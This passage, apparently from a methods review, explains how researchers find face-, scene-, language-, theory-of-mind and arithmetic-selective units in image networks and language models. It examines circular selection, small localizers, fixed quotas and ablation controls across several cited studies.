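Dipani and Ratan Murty then looked for the kinds of photograph that accounted for the gap. Such a search can easily become circular, because some of the 515 photographs will show a large difference between a network and a brain by chance, and a researcher who studies those photographs will nearly always find something they have in common.

They therefore formed their ideas using one person, one network and the 515 photographs, then tested those ideas on seven other people, 350 other photographs and ten networks. This guards against peculiarities of the person and the network as well as those of the photographs.

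Three differences held up in the second step. Face-selective units distinguished human faces from animal faces more sharply than the fusiform face area did. Body-selective units were more affected by whether limbs were visible. The parahippocampal place area responded much less to scenes with people in them, but scene-selective units showed this effect only weakly. Other ideas failed, including a similar difference between human and animal bodies, and the researchers report those failures too. Readers could not have told which ideas would hold up without the second step.

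### Why another study found close agreement

Janini and Cichy reached a more favourable conclusion. Across 40 kinds of images, the responses of their scene-selective units had an average correlation of 0.93 with those of the parahippocampal place area, or 0.83 without the scene images. The correlation between face-selective units and the fusiform face area was 0.73.

These correlations measure something different from those of Dipani and Ratan Murty. Janini and Cichy had 5,152 images, about 129 of each of 40 kinds, and compared the average response to each kind. They also averaged over 32 people. Averaging over images removes the differences between pictures of the same kind, so the result depends on whether the units and the brain rank the 40 kinds alike.

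For example, suppose half of the variation in responses is between kinds of image and half is between pictures of the same kind, and a group of units correlates with the brain at 0.9 on the first part and 0.3 on the second. The correlation across individual pictures is then (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.6. Averaging responses over 129 pictures of the same kind almost removes the second part, so the correlation rises to about 0.9.

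The images also differed. Janini and Cichy chose their 40 kinds of image to reproduce known effects, such as a preference for rounded objects or empty rooms, so the kinds differ in ways likely to produce strong responses. The 515 photographs showed ordinary scenes with faces, bodies and objects together.

The two studies' results for faces are closer than their conclusions suggest. Dipani and Ratan Murty's best-scoring network fell 0.32 short of 0.98, which gives a corrected correlation of roughly 0.66, compared with 0.73 for Janini and Cichy. Janini and Cichy call their result substantial agreement, but the reliability of their brain data was 0.985, so their face-selective units also fell well short of what was possible. The two studies differ clearly only for scenes, with correlations of roughly 0.70 and 0.93.

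The detailed tests support the same conclusion. Janini and Cichy's face-selective units responded more to animal faces and to objects that look like faces than to ordinary objects, as the fusiform face area does. Only one of the eight networks responded more to cartoon faces than to objects, and four did the opposite. For pictures of eyes alone, four networks matched the brain's preference and three showed the reverse. The result for animal faces doesn't contradict that of Dipani and Ratan Murty, because a unit can respond more to animal faces than to objects but still much less than to human faces.

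Prince and colleagues used the same 515 photographs but a more flexible method. They predicted each voxel from a weighted combination of face-selective units, after fitting the weights on other photographs. The predictions correlated with activity at an average of 0.58 in part of the fusiform face area and 0.69 in the parahippocampal place area. They allowed only positive weights and pushed most of them to zero. With ordinary regression, even scene-selective units predicted the face regions reasonably well, because a negative weight turns a preference for scenes into a preference for everything else. A good prediction is therefore weaker evidence of the units' own preferences when the method can recombine units more freely.

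### What happens when the units are switched off

Similarity to a brain region does not show whether a network uses its face-selective units. Prince and colleagues tested this with the ablation experiment described earlier, in which they set all the face-selective units to zero. Their trained AlexNet sorted photographs into 1,000 categories through an added output stage, and an answer counted as correct if the right category was among its top five guesses. The intact network averaged 61.5% correct.

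None of the 1,000 categories is "face", so the researchers had to find which ones depended on these units. They used half of the test photographs to identify the ten categories whose accuracy fell most when the units were switched off, and the other half to measure the size of the fall. Using the same photographs for both would have exaggerated the fall, just as selecting units and measuring their selectivity on the same images exaggerates their selectivity. On the second half, accuracy for the ten categories fell by an average of 53.2 percentage points. When the researchers switched off the scene-selective units instead, accuracy for the same ten categories rose by 2.4 points.

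The categories that lost the most accuracy were several breeds of dog and objects often photographed with people, such as seat belts and cradles. The units that a localizer labels "face-selective" were therefore also important for recognizing dogs. Categories that activated the units more strongly before ablation generally lost more accuracy afterwards, with an average correlation of −0.57 across the four groups of selective units. The correlation was close to zero when the researchers removed the same number of random units from each layer.

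The random control shows that the damage depends on which units are removed, not just how many. The scene-selective units are a stricter control because they also share similar preferences. Removing them did not harm performance on the ten categories.

This seems to conflict with Dipani and Ratan Murty's finding that removing selective units barely affects predictions of brain activity. But they fitted new weights after removing the units, so other units with related information could take over. Prince and colleagues did not retrain the network or its output stage, so the remaining units could not compensate. Their result shows that the intact network relied on the selective units to recognize certain categories, but not that the rest of the network lacked the information. Retraining only the output stage after removing the units, then measuring accuracy on new photographs, would show how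 much of the loss the other units could make up.

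## Units located in language models with few stimuli and a fixed quota

Ablation plays an even larger part in research on language models, where researchers usually search for selective units and then switch them off. A language model processes text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token. Most language models pass each token through a stack of similar blocks, and in these studies a unit is usually one of the numbers that a block produces for a token.

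The selection problem is often worse in language models than in image networks. A language model of moderate size has more than 100,000 candidate units, the stimuli are few because someone has to write them, and many studies keep a fixed share of the units whether or not any are selective.

### From sentences and non-words to a list of units

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed the stimuli that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language regions. Their search works as follows:

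1. Give the model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, cutting each off after 12 tokens.
2. Record every unit's activation at the last token. Llama-3-8B has 32 blocks with 4,096 units each, which makes 131,072 units.
3. Calculate a t-value for each unit from the size of its activations, ignoring their sign.
4. Keep the units with the highest t-values, usually the top 1%. In Llama-3-8B, that is 1,310 units.

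Because the search ignores the sign, a unit that averages −3 for sentences and −1 for non-words counts as preferring sentences.

AlKhamissi and colleagues then set the selected units to zero. Before this, all the models they tried continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". Afterwards the models produced gibberish, whereas zeroing the same number of random units left the ending intact or nearly so. Across ten models and three language benchmarks, zeroing the top 0.125% of units had a large effect on scores (an effect size of 0.8, compared with 0.1 for random units).

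In tests on new text, the selected units responded more to sentences than to scrambled words, sentences with invented content words, or scrambled non-words. They also responded more to ordinary language than to equations and C++ code.

These extra conditions help to rule out a tokenization cue in the localizer. Models split an unfamiliar non-word into more tokens than a common word, so 12 tokens cover most of a sentence but only a few non-words, and the last token in a non-word list is often a fragment. A unit that merely responds to whole, familiar words would therefore pass the search. But such a unit should respond to scrambled words about as strongly as to sentences, and on average the selected units did not.

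### What a quota returns with ten stories

AlKhamissi and colleagues used the same method to look for units involved in theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or want. Their localizer, also from brain imaging, has ten stories about someone with a false belief and ten about an outdated photograph, map or sign. Ten stories of each kind can be enough in a brain scan, where each voxel pools many cells and researchers know roughly where to look. In a language model, researchers have to use the same few stories to rank over 100,000 separate units.

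The table shows what the top 1% of units would look like if no unit distinguished the two conditions. The rows match the numbers of stimuli that AlKhamissi and colleagues used for theory of mind, arithmetic and language.

| Stimuli per condition | Lowest measured d in the top 1% | Average measured d in the top 1% | Average d on new stimuli |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.14 | 1.35 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0 |
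| 240 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0 |

With ten stories per condition, the selected units would appear to respond more to a random false-belief story than to a random photograph story about 83% of the time. The search would also miss many units with real preferences. If such units were rare, one with a true d of 1.0 would have only about a 40% chance of reaching the top 1%.

AlKhamissi and colleagues found that their theory-of-mind units were more scattered across layers than their language units, and suggested that the small number of stories may be the reason. Units that were mostly false positives would probably be scattered too, but so would the units of a real system spread over many layers.

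More stimuli do not help if the conditions also differ in a property other than the one being studied. The arithmetic localizer compared 100 hard problems, which used numbers between 100 and 200, with 100 easy ones, which used numbers up to 20. A unit that responds to three-digit numbers would pass this test, even on any number of new problems made by the same rule.

Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, used a selection rule that can select no units. They compared 160 sentences with 160 non-word strings, kept units that passed at a false discovery rate of 0.05, and discarded clusters of fewer than ten neighbouring units. They then measured the remaining clusters on different stimuli, and the responses mostly matched those of the brain's language regions. The cluster rule protects less against false positives than it seems to, because they had trained the model to make neighbouring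 units respond alike, so false positives would also tend to form clusters.

### Whether the preference carries over to new text

Researchers can test a list of units by measuring the units' preference on new stimuli, repeating the search to see whether it selects the same units, or removing the units to see whether performance suffers.

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) looked for single units selective for concepts such as Paris or Einstein. In a representative model, the most selective units had a d′ of about 6 on the sentences used to choose them and about 2 on held-out sentences. For several concepts, the held-out d′ was below the level they found for made-up concepts.

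In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) used much larger stimulus sets than the ten-story localizer to study whether theory of mind shares units with pragmatic reasoning, the ability to work out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words. They had an AI model write 100 items for each condition, based on examples from brain-imaging studies. The items covered false beliefs, communicative intent, beliefs in economic games and moral intent.

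They made eight localizers from these materials. Five simple localizers compared all target items with all control items. Three conjunctive localizers scored each unit by its lowest t-value across every pairing of a target condition with a control condition, much like a test against every category. Each localizer selected only statistically significant units, up to 1% of the model. A localizer could therefore select fewer units than its quota, and one of the conjunctive localizers often did.

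The localizers were tested on 20 models with ten-fold cross-validation. In each fold, a t-test was run on the selected units' activations for the held-out 10% of items.

| Localizer | Significant folds out of ten |
|---|---|
| All materials pooled; moral intent; economic games | At least 9 |
| Communicative intent (simple); false beliefs (simple) | At least 8 |
| Communicative intent (conjunctive); false beliefs (conjunctive) | 5 to 7 |

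The eighth localizer was not reported because of a coding error. If the selected units had no preference, about one fold in 20 would be significant, so even five significant folds out of ten is well above chance. But any two selection sets share 80 of their 90 items per condition, so the folds are not independent confirmations. The test was also two-sided, so a fold could count as significant even if the preference had reversed.

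The ranking of the localizers partly reflects how sensitive each test was. The pooled localizer had about 140 held-out items in each fold, while the economic-games localizer had 20. The stricter rule for the conjunctive localizers may have left fewer units to average, so their lower rate does not mean that their units are less selective.

The same AI model generated the held-out items and the rest from the same instructions, so they share any cue in the materials. In one economic-games example, the target and control items tell the same story and differ only in the final question, which is about what a player believes in the target item and how much money the player will have in the control item. Tsvilodub and colleagues recorded activations just before the answer, so a unit that responds to whether the answer will be an explanation or an amount of money could separate the two conditions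 in every fold.

### Whether a new search selects the same units

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, searched for units with BLiMP, a benchmark that has 1,000 pairs of sentences for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. One sentence in each pair is grammatical and the other is not. For each phenomenon, they split the pairs in half, found the top 1% of units separately with each half, and counted how many units were on both lists.

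Averaged over seven models, the two lists shared between 63% and 95% of their units, depending on the phenomenon. Two random lists would share 1%. As a control, the researchers took only the grammatical sentences, randomly labelled half of them "ungrammatical", and repeated the procedure. The lists then shared 1.03% of their units, so the search does not return the same erratic units regardless of the labels.

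Kryvosheieva and colleagues also take this control as evidence against effects of BLiMP's sentence templates. The control shows that the templates alone do not produce the overlap, but like any shuffling of labels, it cannot rule out a cue specific to the stimulus set. Their searches on three other benchmarks are better evidence, because the units found there overlapped with the BLiMP units more than chance would predict (p = 0.03). One of these benchmarks had only 40 sentence pairs. Twenty pairs are apparently too few for a stable list of units, since searches on the two halves of this benchmark agreed less with each other than searches on the full benchmark agreed with BLiMP.

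If two searches select the same units, that is strong evidence that those units have a preference, but units selected only once may have one too. If 20% of a model's units preferred grammatical sentences equally strongly, two searches with a 1% quota would share only about 5% of their selected units, even though every selected unit had a real preference.

The overlap also depends on how the search treats correlated units. Cavus and colleagues repeated a search for "hallucination neurons", and the overlaps they found are about 62% to 82% when converted to a share of each list, the measure used for BLiMP. These figures look similar to the result for grammar, but their searches used resamples of the same answers, while the two halves of BLiMP shared no sentence pairs.

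Ranking units by t-value scores each one separately, so similar units tend to enter the list together. Cavus and colleagues' classifier instead tends to keep one unit from a group of similar units and drop the rest. When they changed its penalty to spread weight across similar units, at most a quarter of the units it had originally chosen still ranked at the top.

A stable list of units can also reflect the selection rule more than the model. Wu and colleagues looked for units tuned to the number in sentences such as "The number is 17". When they ranked units by linear correlation with the number, they found only units whose activation rose or fell steadily as the number increased. When they used a criterion that allowed for peaks, they found peaked units in all 17 models, although these were rare among the best-tuned units in one model family. Repeating the first search would have missed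 them again, because linear correlation gives a low score to a unit that responds most to a number in the middle of the range.

They checked the peaked units by writing the numbers as words instead of digits. In three model families, the correlation between a unit's responses to the two formats averaged 0.59 to 0.70, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for random units. Much of the tuning therefore carried over to a format that had not been used to select the units.

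### When ablation is an independent check

If a unit is on the list by chance, removing it should do no more harm on average than removing a random unit. If removing the listed units does more harm than that, it is evidence that the search found something, even if the researchers never measured the units' preference again.

The benchmark must not reuse the localizer's items. A search may select units because of quirks in those items, and removing the units could then change the model's answers to the same items more than its answers to new ones. The studies met this condition in different ways, and they also used different controls:

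| Study | What the researchers tested after ablation | Units removed for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | Separate benchmarks | Random units |
| Kryvosheieva and colleagues | The other half of BLiMP | Random units |
| Tsvilodub and colleagues | Separate benchmarks | Units that responded least to the contrast |
| *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* | Separate benchmarks | Random units and the lowest-ranked units |
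| Cavus and colleagues | Held-out questions | Random units from the same layers |
| Wu and colleagues | Held-out sentences | Random units |

Random controls are essential because removing any large group of units does some damage. Kryvosheieva and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, at three quotas:

| Share of units removed | Loss from selected units | Loss from random units |
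|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| 1% | 7.61 | 1.68 |
| 5% | 15.17 | 12.72 |

The selected units caused the largest total loss at 5%, but they also differed least from random units at that level. These results are averages across models, and the loss varied widely between models, from 0.76 to 20.91 points at 1%.

The results also depend on what replaces the removed activations. When the researchers replaced them with an average activation instead of zero, the loss at 1% was 7.88 points for selected units and 5.82 for random ones. The average was a single value computed over all units, and it was close to zero in five of the seven models. The extra loss from random units, compared with zeroing, therefore probably came mainly from the other two models, where the average may have been far from what many units normally produce.

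Random units are a weak control if they come from different layers than the selected units. In Llama-3-8B, ablating a random 1% of units removes about 41 from each layer. If all 1,310 selected units were in one layer, ablating them would remove almost a third of that layer. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that their language units clustered in particular layers, so part of the extra damage could have come from concentrating the ablation in those layers. Drawing the random units from the same layers as the selected units, as Cavus and colleagues did, removes this difference.

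### Conflicting results for theory of mind and mathematics

AlKhamissi and colleagues found the expected effect for language in all ten models. Removing the arithmetic units hurt performance on hard mathematics questions more than on easy ones in only three of the ten, and removing the theory-of-mind units had the expected effect in only four.

Their summary figure gives significant p-values for these groups of three and four models. This is circular analysis applied to models instead of units, because they grouped the models by whether ablation had the expected effect, then tested for that effect in the models that had shown it. They could have avoided this by testing all ten models together or by testing the groups of three and four on new questions.

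*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* repeated the experiment on 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, using the same kind of localizers, including the ten stories per condition. It removed the top 1%, the bottom 1% or a random 1% of units. Across three theory-of-mind benchmarks and three mathematical ones, removing the top units did not lower accuracy significantly more than removing the controls. On MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, removing the bottom units lowered accuracy most.

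Removing the units found with the arithmetic localizer hurt performance on all three theory-of-mind benchmarks more than removing the units found with the theory-of-mind stories did. The paper concludes that these results cast doubt on whether contrast localizers can find the units that matter for a task.

The results are a serious problem for the ten-story localizer, but they do not show that the selected units have no preference. If the ranking ran from the most positive t-value to the most negative, the bottom units in the arithmetic search preferred easy problems to hard ones, and such units could well be important for arithmetic. The units' locations could also explain the cross-task result, since AlKhamissi and colleagues found that arithmetic units clustered in particular layers while theory-of-mind units were more scattered.

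Tsvilodub and colleagues chose a better low-scoring control, the units whose t-values were closest to zero. On the scale of their statistical model, removing the theory-of-mind units reduced accuracy on theory-of-mind tasks by 0.25 compared with the intact models, but by only 0.06 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.11) compared with removing the control units. For pragmatic tasks, the reductions were 0.30 and 0.07. If both comparisons use the same scale, removing the control units reduced accuracy about three quarters as much as removing the theory-of-mind units did.

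Some of that apparent damage may arise because the researchers kept only the benchmarks on which each intact model scored above chance. A model that guesses on some questions can reach such a score partly by luck. Any disturbance to the model changes its guesses, so it tends to lose some of those lucky answers after either kind of ablation. The comparison with the control is therefore more trustworthy than the comparison with the intact model.

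Their results support a small effect specific to the selected units, mainly those found with the false-belief and economic-games localizers. Removing these units also made the models worse at tracking objects as a text describes changes to them, so the units may help with following a situation in general, not just with representing beliefs.

### Chinese and English units

Researchers can learn more by removing two sets of units and measuring both abilities. Wu and colleagues looked for units important for Chinese and for English in 17 models. For each language, they estimated how much removing each unit would raise the model's prediction error and ranked the units by that estimate. They then removed the top units and measured the error on 44 held-out sentences in each language.

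Removing the Chinese-selective units hurt Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models. Removing the English-selective units had a significantly larger effect on English than on Chinese in only five models, and the difference was not significant in the other 12.

One possible explanation is that these models' Chinese is easier to damage than their English. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing the Chinese-selective units raised the error by 8.8 more for Chinese than for English. Removing the English-selective units also raised the error more for Chinese, by 4.2. If any damage affects Chinese more, the first result makes the Chinese units look more specific than they are, and the second makes the English units look less specific than they are.

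Adding the two differences cancels this general effect. For Llama-3.1-70B, the sum is 8.8 − 4.2 = 4.6, so each set of units still did relatively more harm to its own language. Wu and colleagues found a sum significantly above zero in all 17 models. The evidence that some units are language-specific is therefore stronger than the English result alone suggests.

The asymmetry also depended on how the units were ranked. When Wu and colleagues instead ranked units by how much more active they were for one language than for the other, the effect was significant for Chinese in seven of the nine models tested and for English also in seven.

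*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* extended this design to 46 tasks in four domains and selected units by their estimated effect on the model's output. Ablation on the same problems is then not an independent check, because the selection already used an estimate of what removing the units would do. The study instead removed the units found with one task and tested the model on another.

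| Units found with a task in | Loss of accuracy on other tasks in the same domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | Under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Here, the units from other domains are controls that are just as important to the model, so this comparison is stronger evidence of specialization than one with random units. However, some tasks in the same domain are closely related, such as arithmetic problems in different formats, so part of the difference may come from shared wording or layout.

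AlKhamissi and colleagues say they could not show that other abilities survived when they removed the language units found with sentences and non-words, because the models could no longer understand any question. The later study removed only 0.1% of units, chosen with narrow grammatical tasks, and the models could still reason but made grammatical errors.

### When the tests disagree

The three kinds of evidence do not always agree. The moral-intent localizer of Tsvilodub and colleagues was among the most reliable in cross-validation, but removing its units did not reduce theory-of-mind performance credibly more than removing the control units. Across 67 grammatical phenomena, Kryvosheieva and colleagues found no significant relationship between how consistently a search selected the same units and how much accuracy fell when those units were removed.

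A unit can have a reliable preference that the rest of the model does not use. A unit with no preference can still be important, for example if the model needs it to process all text. Wu and colleagues found that forcing the most concept-selective units to stay active made the model's output worse instead of making the model write about the concept.

Cavus and colleagues found nine "hallucination neurons" in Gemma 3 4B. On held-out trivia questions, predictions from these units ranked a random hallucinated answer as more likely to be hallucinated than a random correct one 81% of the time. But removing the units lowered the share of correct answers only from 49.6% to 47.2%, compared with 48.2% after removing random units from the same layers. In a medical version of the model, accuracy on biomedical questions fell from 48.6% to 47.7% without the selected units, but rose to 50.4% without random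 ones.

Cavus and colleagues conclude that the selected units have a significant effect beyond the random baseline, but the significance test they report compares the ablated model with the intact one, not with the model that lost random units. The direction of the effect is also surprising, because if these units caused hallucination, removing them should have made the answers more accurate.

Most of the selected units have close substitutes elsewhere in the model, so the small effect does not prove that they are unimportant either. Cavus and colleagues propose comparing the selected units with others that are highly correlated with them. Another test would be to remove each selected unit together with its substitutes, and compare the loss with the loss from removing equally large groups of correlated units in the same layers.
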